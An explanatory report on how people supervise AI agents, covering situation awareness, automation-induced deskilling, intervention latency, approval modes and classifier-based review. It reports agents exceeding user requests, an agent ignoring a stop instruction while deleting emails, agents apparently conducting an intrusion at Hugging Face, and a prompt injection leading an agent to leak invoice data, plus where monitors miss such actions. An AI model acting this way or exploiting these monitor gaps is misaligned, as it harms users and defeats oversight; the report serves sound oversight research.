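A rested operator who reads every prompt can still step in too late or choose the wrong correction if she has lost track of what the agent is doing. Psychologists call the knowledge she lacks situation awareness. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

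Suppose the invoice agent works through a backlog while Amira is on the phone. When she looks back at the screen, she sees that it has paid 14 invoices, including three from one supplier to an account number she doesn't recognize (perception). She remembers that this supplier has used the same bank for years, so the money has probably gone to a stranger (comprehension). She also knows that two more of the supplier's invoices are waiting and that the agent will reach them within a minute (projection). She might think nothing of the new number if she lacked comprehension, or finish her call before dealing with the problem if she lacked projection.

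People who watch a system instead of operating it tend to lose situation awareness, and then respond slowly or badly when the system fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Complacency and lapses of attention contribute to it. Watching is also more passive than operating and gives people less feedback on how the work is going.

### More automation, harder recovery

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, gave people varying amounts of help and then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had full automation perceived the facts about as well as those who had navigated by themselves, but understood them less well. Awareness held up better when people kept some control over the decisions. If agents have the same effect,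 showing more of the trace won't solve the problem, because it mostly helps people perceive what the agent did.

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task and the automation failed several times. While the automation was working, people did best when the computer carried out the actions. But when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

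In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree rises as a system does more to gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
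|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helps while it works but makes its failures harder to handle. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall the farthest. The evidence on situation awareness is mixed. Five experiments found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

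The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, though this figure seems to rest on only two experiments. An AI agent is well past the boundary because it chooses actions and carries them out. But most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the analysis recorded whether each effect was statistically significant, not how large it was. Some human factors researchers also doubt that laboratory trends can predict performance in complex workplaces.

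### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator who is out of the loop may catch up after a few minutes of reading the trace, but a lost skill takes longer to recover. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes away the practice its supervisors need. She was writing about industrial plants, where operators watched an automatic controller and took over when something went wrong.

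Her argument starts with manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. People also usually take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

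Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. They build it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that their successors would never have run the process by hand. An accounts office could face the same problem in ten years if none of its clerks has ever matched an invoice to an order without an agent.

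Operators also need a current picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information. An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a fault, which hides it from the operator until the controller can no longer cope. Similarly, a coding agent could repeatedly work around a failing component, so that the user learns of the problem only when the workarounds stop working.

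Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work. She supported these points with earlier studies and examples from industry, but the paper is mainly an argument and doesn't measure how fast skills decline.

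### Evidence that AI use weakens skills

Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, which, on this account, weakens their judgement and makes them worse at supervising the agent. Beginners may never learn enough to take over.

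The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and inattentive users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users even less attentive.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while following a plan in progress. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The difference from search engines explains why supervising agents is hard, but it doesn't show that the difficulty causes lasting harm.

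Someone who performs badly without an agent may have lost a skill, may need time to catch up with the task, or may have got used to waiting for help. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test people without AI before they use it, soon afterwards, and again after several weeks of working unaided. Only a lasting loss would still show in the final test. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper contains no such test, and the research on skill loss mostly concerns AI that gives advice or writes text.

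For example, they cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which recorded the brain activity of 54 people and found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who wrote essays with a language model. Less brain activity is expected when a machine does part of the work, and it doesn't show that anybody has lost an ability. It is more worrying that people who had used the language model still showed weaker connectivity when they wrote without it in a later session, but only 18 people took part in that session.

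A study of doctors gives stronger evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and detecting a rare target is close to what operators of agents do. But other changes during those months could have contributed to the drop, and nobody tested whether detection recovered after a period without AI. The doctors may have lost some skill, or searched less actively because they were used to seeing the growths marked.

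Some skills survive long disuse. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less automation than usual. Their handling of the aircraft was rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognizing instrument failures. These mental skills seemed to hold up better in pilots who stayed engaged while the automation was flying. If so, people who actively follow an automated system's work may keep more of their skill than people who supervise it passively. However, the pilots were tested on only one occasion, so the study compared them with each other and did not measure how their skills changed over time.

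Beginners may learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The group with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered later.

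These results support a weaker claim than Mitchell and colleagues make. Relying on AI can leave people less able to do the work without it, at least for a while, and can keep beginners from learning it. Nobody has shown that supervising agents makes people permanently worse at supervising them. In the experiment on silent defects described earlier, experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people caught, though the comparison included only 36 people. An office can reasonably have its clerks process some invoices by hand each week, because this costs little and would help whether the problem is lost skill or a passive habit.

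### The parts of response latency

Even an operator who has kept her skills needs time to step in. Response latency is the time from the first sign of trouble until a correction takes effect. It has five parts: noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and waiting for the system to stop. In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to delete old newsletters from a mailbox, and the agent starts deleting emails from clients, one every second.

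| Part of the delay | What happens | Seconds | Messages deleted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The user glances at the screen and sees unfamiliar deletions | 30 | 30 |
| Understanding | She opens one and realizes that it came from a client | 15 | 45 |
| Deciding | She weighs stopping the agent against letting it finish | 5 | 50 |
| Acting | She finds the right window and presses the stop button | 6 | 56 |
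| Stopping | The mail server finishes a batch that the agent has already sent | 10 | 66 |

A more prominent stop button that let her stop the agent four seconds sooner would save four messages. An alert after the fifth deletion would save 22 messages if she noticed it within three seconds. But if she were away for the first ten minutes, the agent would delete 636 messages, almost all of them because she noticed too late.

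She could also press the button as soon as something looked odd and investigate afterwards, which would reduce her loss from 66 messages to 46. That makes sense when stopping does little harm and she can easily restart the job, but less so when a half-finished job causes its own damage. Similarly, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for industrial plants where it is simple and inexpensive, but points out that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilized instead.

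The agent's speed matters as much as the user's. At one message every ten seconds, she would lose six or seven messages during the same delays. If the agent had to wait for her approval after every 20 deletions, it could delete at most 20 without her consent, however slowly she reacted. Bainbridge says that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

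### Drivers who take back control

Researchers have measured this kind of delay most thoroughly in cars that partly drive themselves. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from an alert, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

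Drivers holding a device, such as a telephone, took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers taking over for the second time in an experiment were a second faster than on their first attempt, which suggests that even one rehearsal helps. Takeovers were also about 1.4 seconds faster when the alert used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, although few studies made this comparison.

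People took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time. The longest average take-over time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. So take-over times partly reflect how quickly people choose to respond. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that people with more time took over later but did it better.

Some people take much longer than others to step in, so a system that allows exactly the average time will fail for many drivers. Individual times also varied more in conditions with longer average times, with a correlation of 0.82, so adding a fixed safety margin may not be enough in the slower conditions.

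These figures are probably too low for people who supervise agents. The drivers already knew how to drive, and most of them got an alert to take over. They could see the hazard through the windscreen, while an operator may have to read a page of text and open several files to find out what has gone wrong. Take-over time also ends with the driver's first action, so it leaves out the time the car needs to slow down. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

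### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the six seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
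|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her telephone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Judges that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Has not braked hard | Begins to steer |

The operator had been streaming a television programme. She began to steer about a second after looking up, much faster than the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Nearly all of her delay was in noticing. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

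It also criticized the company. Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was supposed to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take control, but the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, reduced the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked the recordings that showed whether operators were watching the road.

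An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for most drivers. With an alert at 5.6 seconds, a driver with the average take-over time would have acted with almost three seconds to spare. But the software had not identified the object as a pedestrian then, and an operator who heard an alert for every misclassified object would soon learn to ignore the sound. The company relied on the operator to make up for the software's uncertainty, but gave her no signal when a classification was uncertain.

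### Delays in correcting agents

With an agent, the delay can come after the operator has noticed an error and acted. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. She had noticed the error and responded, but her instruction was text for the agent to interpret, and nothing forced the agent to obey it. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that human intervention may come too late once an agent is running. The stopping time, one of the five parts of latency, has no upper bound unless software outside the model can cut off the agent's access.

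In other cases, people notice the harm but don't know whose agent caused it. An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. That was nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure. Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion, so the remaining delay was in identifying who was responsible. Until OpenAI's engineers knew, they could not begin to contain the agents in response to the attack. A faster stop button would not have shortened this delay, but records that let a victim trace an action back to the agent's operator might have.

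### How many agents one person can supervise

All of these delays grow when one person supervises several agents. Research on people who control groups of robots offers a simple estimate of the limit, called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it needs attention. If each agent works alone for twelve minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the operator can attend to four others while the first one works. One operator can therefore manage an estimated five agents (12/3 + 1).

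This works only if the agents need her exactly in turn. In practice, two may need her at once after several minutes when none did, and she can't use the idle minutes to help them in advance. The table shows what a standard queueing model predicts if the two times average twelve and three minutes but vary randomly.

| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she attends to an agent |
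|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 0.6 minutes |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes |

With five agents, she is free for a fifth of her time, but each agent waits nearly four minutes on average. If the agents stop and wait for her, the office loses only time. If they carry on, the wait adds to her response latency, and an agent that deletes one message a second would delete more than 220 messages before she looked at it.

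The estimate also depends on what interaction time includes. Each time Amira returns to an agent, she has to recall its task and find out what it has done since her last visit. If this takes two minutes in addition to the three she needs to deal with the problem, the estimate falls to 3.4 agents. If she needed 15 minutes to get a feel for the work, as some of Bainbridge's plant operators did, she could not keep up with even two agents.

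Neglect time is even harder to measure. When an agent starts paying the wrong account, its neglect time ends with the first bad payment, but the agent has no reason to ask a question at that point. If an office used the average time between an agent's questions as its measure, it could therefore overestimate neglect time.

Agents may also need attention at the same time because they share a fault. If all five rely on the same false supplier note, and the supplier's complaint sets off an alert for each, the last agent waits twelve minutes while Amira deals with the other four. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene as one way groups of agents can fail. Amira would do better to pause all five at once and look for the common cause, if she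 has a control that can do so and realizes in time that the alerts concern the same note.

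## Dividing decisions between people and automated modes

One person can attend to only a few agents at once, so agents must do most of their work unsupervised. Someone therefore has to settle in advance which decisions go to a person and which to software. Engineers call this function allocation, and they have dealt with it since they began automating aircraft and control rooms.

### From Fitts's list to four functions

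In 1951, a committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. It listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and using judgement, and machines as better at fast and forceful movements, repetition, calculation and doing many things at once. Designers could use the list to give each task to whichever was better at it.

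Such a list goes out of date, since language models can now improvise and recall facts. It also assumes that tasks can be divided cleanly between people and machines, but a clerk's judgement about a payment depends on facts that the agent has looked up. Bainbridge complained that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation in place of a choice between person and machine. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person. At level 8, it informs the person only if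 asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10, it acts and ignores the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, pointed out that one system can have different levels of automation for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The invoice agent performs all four when it reads the mailbox, matches the invoice to the order, chooses the payment and sends it.

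An approval prompt changes only the third function, by giving the clerk a veto over the agent's choice. She still has to judge the payment by an account number that the agent took from its own notes. The office could instead have ordinary software fetch the number from a register of confirmed suppliers. The agent would then gather less of the information, and the clerk would have something to compare, without any added prompts.

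### Five ways to run an agent

Current agent products offer five main modes, which differ mostly in who chooses the action.

| Mode | What the person decides | Approximate level for choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether each proposed action goes ahead | 5 |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the plan is right; the agent chooses the steps | 5 for the plan, 7 for the steps |
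| Standing rules | "Allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action | 7 under "allow", 5 under "ask"; "never" leaves the action to the person |
| Automated review with escalation | Only what a second model or a rule sends on | 7 for what passes, 5 for what reaches the person |
| No review | Nothing, unless she interrupts | 7 or higher |

Level 7 applies if the operator reads the trace, but level 8 is a better description if she opens it only when something has gone wrong. Level 6 is missing from the table, but Yan suggests using it for reversible actions, with a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

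People who use coding agents already divide decisions roughly as plan approval does. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. These percentages are rough, because a Claude model listed the decisions and judged who had made them. Users Anthropic rated as experts in the task also delegated more, and each of their messages set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

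Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of automated review with escalation. Anthropic describes three tiers. In the first, the agent can read and search files, and take actions that the user's narrow standing rules allow, without approval. In the second, it can also change files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes through version control. In the third, a classifier, itself a second Claude model, checks all other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't persuade it to approve an action.

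The classifier first makes a quick pass that flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower pass then clears most of those harmless actions, leaving 0.4% flagged, but it also clears some harmful ones. Together, the two passes missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

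When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts. People therefore see some of the actions the classifier blocks but get no prompt about those it wrongly allows. The classifier could easily miss the invoice agent's false payment, because the user asked the agent to pay the March invoices, this is a March invoice, and the classifier receives neither the agent's notes nor the supplier's emails. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

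### Learning when to ask

Instead of following a fixed rule, a system can learn which cases a person is more likely to get right. Machine learning researchers call this learning to defer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. A classifier predicts the answer to a case x, and a second component decides whether to use that prediction or hand the case to a human expert. Training penalizes every wrong final answer equally, whoever gave it. The best policy is then to hand over the case when

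P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(classifier is right | x)

Suppose software judges payments to long-standing accounts correctly 99.9% of the time and Amira does so 99% of the time. The software should decide those payments. For a new account, the software might be right 70% of the time and Amira, who can telephone the supplier, 95%, so she should decide. But if an invoice is so badly scanned that the software is right 60% of the time and Amira 55%, the software should decide that too. A system that escalated every case in which its confidence was low would send that invoice to Amira, who is more likely to judge it wrongly.

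The rule treats a miss and a needless correction as equally bad. An office that considers a false payment 100 times worse than a delay would have to compare the expected harm of each choice instead. It would also need records of cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer are known.

Standard learning to defer assumes that the expert's accuracy never changes. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) present FALCON, a system that models accuracy as a function of how many cases the expert has already decided. As that number grows, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90%, climbs to 100% and sinks towards 70%. Handing over a case now makes the expert less accurate on later cases, so FALCON learns to save the expert for the cases where human judgement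 helps most, within a limit on how many cases the expert may get.

Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert was right on recent cases instead of assuming that accuracy follows a particular curve, so it can also respond when somebody recovers after lunch. They cite a mammography workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Both systems beat older methods at classifying images, and Mou and colleagues' system also beat them at detecting hate speech. But the experts in these tests were simulated, even where Mou and colleagues copied the changes in accuracy from real people.

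Using such a system with agents would be difficult because it needs to know when the operator was wrong. If an office counted every approval without a complaint as correct, it would record Amira as nearly perfect, and the system would send her more cases because her mistakes went undetected. FALCON's fatigue curve is also open to doubt, because the large study of a medical advice line found no sign of decision fatigue. A system that relied on an assumed curve to take decisions away from Amira after 40 prompts might do so while she was still better than the software.

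These systems are a modern form of adaptive allocation, in which the division of work changes during the task. Older research also tried giving work back to people. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people watch an automated engine monitor during a simulated flight. People who took over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes detected more of the automation's failures afterwards. Giving operators some manual work can therefore keep them attentive, even though it adds to their workload.

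### When more prompts let more harm through

If people catch less as prompts accumulate, asking them about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan shows how with a formula for the reviewer's reliability, r, which is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of prompts the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the number they can handle before their reliability starts to fall. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the lowest reliability, r_min, at 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action up to prompt 25, 80% of them at prompt 35, and 20% from prompt 65 onwards.

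The table shows this effect for the detector from the section on alerts, which screens 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. The detector sends every action it flags to a reviewer and lets the rest go ahead. The last three columns give the number of harmful actions that get through with three different reviewers, assuming the harmful actions are spread evenly among the prompts.

| Harmful actions sent to the reviewer | Prompts | Turan's reviewer (C = 25) | Reviewer who always catches 60% | Reviewer who catches 17% in the first 50 prompts, then 5% |
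|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 58 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 282 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 9.4 |

Harm more than doubles when Turan's reviewer gets 282 prompts instead of 58. The detector sends the reviewer nearly one more harmful action, but the reviewer's average reliability falls from 81% to 33%.

Turan ran the model on the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier. With a capacity of 25, the least harm got through when the reviewer saw 64% of the actions. At that setting, 42% of the dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best share to review was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. These percentages of dangerous actions are high partly because the test actions were unusually hard to judge.

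No people took part in this study. Turan acknowledges assuming the curve, and also assumed that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. The result depends on the decline, since the reviewer in the table who always catches 60% does better with every additional prompt. The last column uses rates close to those of Anthropic's 1,053 testers. Going above 58 prompts still makes the outcome somewhat worse in that column, but this reviewer prevents so little harm that the number of prompts hardly matters. An office with such a reviewer would do better to let the detector block actions by itself. At the 90% setting, the detector would let one harmful action through and make about 50 needless blocks.

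The order of the prompts also matters. In Turan's model, an extra prompt affects only the prompts that come after it, so harmless prompts do no damage if the reviewer sees the riskiest actions first. A coding agent often can't wait for its actions to be sorted, because each step depends on the last, but the invoice agent could hold a day's payments and list those to new accounts first. This would also help against anyone who tried to hide a harmful action among many harmless requests.

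Turan limits the argument to judgements that nobody can check against an objective answer. Where the answer eventually becomes known, as in bank fraud, Turan recommends measuring how well the person and the software each predict it, and using whichever does better. The invoice office could do this for false supplier accounts instead of assuming a curve, because the real supplier will eventually complain.

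### Rules, approvals and automated review compared

Yan's study, described earlier for its result on standing rules, also included a group with automated review. A model sorted the 18 actions in advance, letting eight go ahead and sending ten to the participant. The seven actions that went beyond the user's request included buying $12 travel insurance, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

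| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 14.5 percentage points less than the group with automated review (plausible range 3 to 26). This difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 20-point difference from approval of each action still was. Yan had recruited some participants later for the rules group alone, but the result was similar among the first 94 participants.

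Many people did not use their rules to block even the actions they had said they didn't want. Every action that involved private data was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". When the agent asked, people approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand it should never take. Yan can't say why this group approved so much, but writing a rule may have made people feel that the system already protected them. The three groups did not reliably differ in how much control people felt they had.

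### Why Anthropic ranks people and software differently

In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked slightly more than the group with automated review, while in Anthropic's test the automated reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people blocked 13.6%. Much of this contradiction arises because the two studies use "review" to mean different things. Anthropic's classifier blocks actions by itself, whereas Yan's model could only allow an action or escalate it to a person. It escalated all seven overreaching actions, so people made the final decision on each of them. If it had blocked what it escalated, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions the task required. On this reading, in both studies a model flagged more harmful actions than people refused, although Yan's evidence comes from only 18 actions.

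That leaves the difference between the people, who caught 60% of harmful actions in Yan's study and 14% in the other. Harmful actions were much more common in Yan's study, at seven in 18, and people miss more when targets are rare. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the required actions, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8. If their sensitivity stayed the same and their threshold for refusing an action rose by 1.34, they would catch only 13.6% of harmful actions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger average rise for rare targets, 1.80, so rarity alone could explain the gap.

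Session length explains much less. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session.

The tasks also differed in ways that could push the result in either direction. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, while Anthropic's testers had to recognize a dangerous command. But Yan's actions were milder, and some people may have wanted them. Of the people who were asked to approve or block each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which counts as a miss only because nobody had asked for the call. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the others. To separate these causes, a researcher could place Yan's seven actions in a simulated day of 200 actions instead of 18.

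### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested.

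These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, including 63 sessions with serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Something like this could happen if the monitoring flags dangerous attempts that the classifier then blocks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind either figure.

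Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The data come only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Many users had standing rules that let shell commands run, so a session with manual approval may contain many commands that nobody approved individually. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage could come from suspending them rather than from the classifier's decisions.

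### How experienced users supervise

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more but also interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy. If people kept the same habits within each mode and only switched modes more often, they might use automatic approval in 40% of sessions instead of 20%. By a rough calculation, raising interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would then require them to interrupt about 21% of turns in sessions with automatic approval and 1% in the others. A difference that large seems unlikely, so something else probably changed too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that everybody starts on manual approval, so some of the shift may just be people finding the settings they prefer. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different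 from the start.

People also seem less involved in harder tasks. In requests from Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the requests sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic warns that the pattern in Claude Code may not carry over to other fields, since people can test software before they release it. A clerk making a payment, for example, can't test it first in the same way.

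### When a person and an AI do better together

Approval prompts and automated review with escalation both rest on the hope that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

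The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

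Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated this work with newer experiments on generative AI and found a similar loss, 0.35 standard deviations across 171 comparisons. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact size of the loss is less certain than its existence.

These experiments mostly measured average performance, and in over 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Somebody who supervises an agent has a different job, which is to catch a few serious errors. She could be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy, as long as she catches those errors. Anthropic's test gives little evidence that people catch them, at least among its testers, who refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier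 let through. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Giving people and AI separate parts of a task may work better than having both judge the same thing. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance, and they showed a gain of 0.22 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. The update found that combinations with some division of labour did better, though other features of those experiments could explain the difference. In the invoice office, software could match amounts and order numbers while Amira telephoned every supplier whose account no longer matched the supplier register, to learn what the software can't find out.

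## Interfaces for reviewing an agent's actions

Amira can call a supplier about a changed account only if her screen shows that the account has changed. Some misses that look like inattention may happen because the screen leaves out the fact the reviewer needs or makes it hard to find.

### What a reviewer has to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user has told it to send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the agent is allowed to use the tool that sends the file, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the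 file name looks ordinary.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A reviewer can recognize a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, from the request alone. Highlighting the recipient's name would expose such a transfer but not the problem with the auditor's file. The invoice agent's false payment also looks fine unless the reviewer checks where the account number came from.

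The reviewer needs the user's original instruction, word for word, to compare with the action. She also needs the action's exact effect (the tool, file, amount and recipient), taken from a record of the real call and not from the agent's description of it. She needs to see the earlier steps that bear on the action and to know whether anybody can undo it, since that determines how much checking it deserves. Hossain and colleagues' design principles cover all of these except reversibility. Under these principles, each claim on the screen should also link to its evidence, and the screen should show where evidence is missing.

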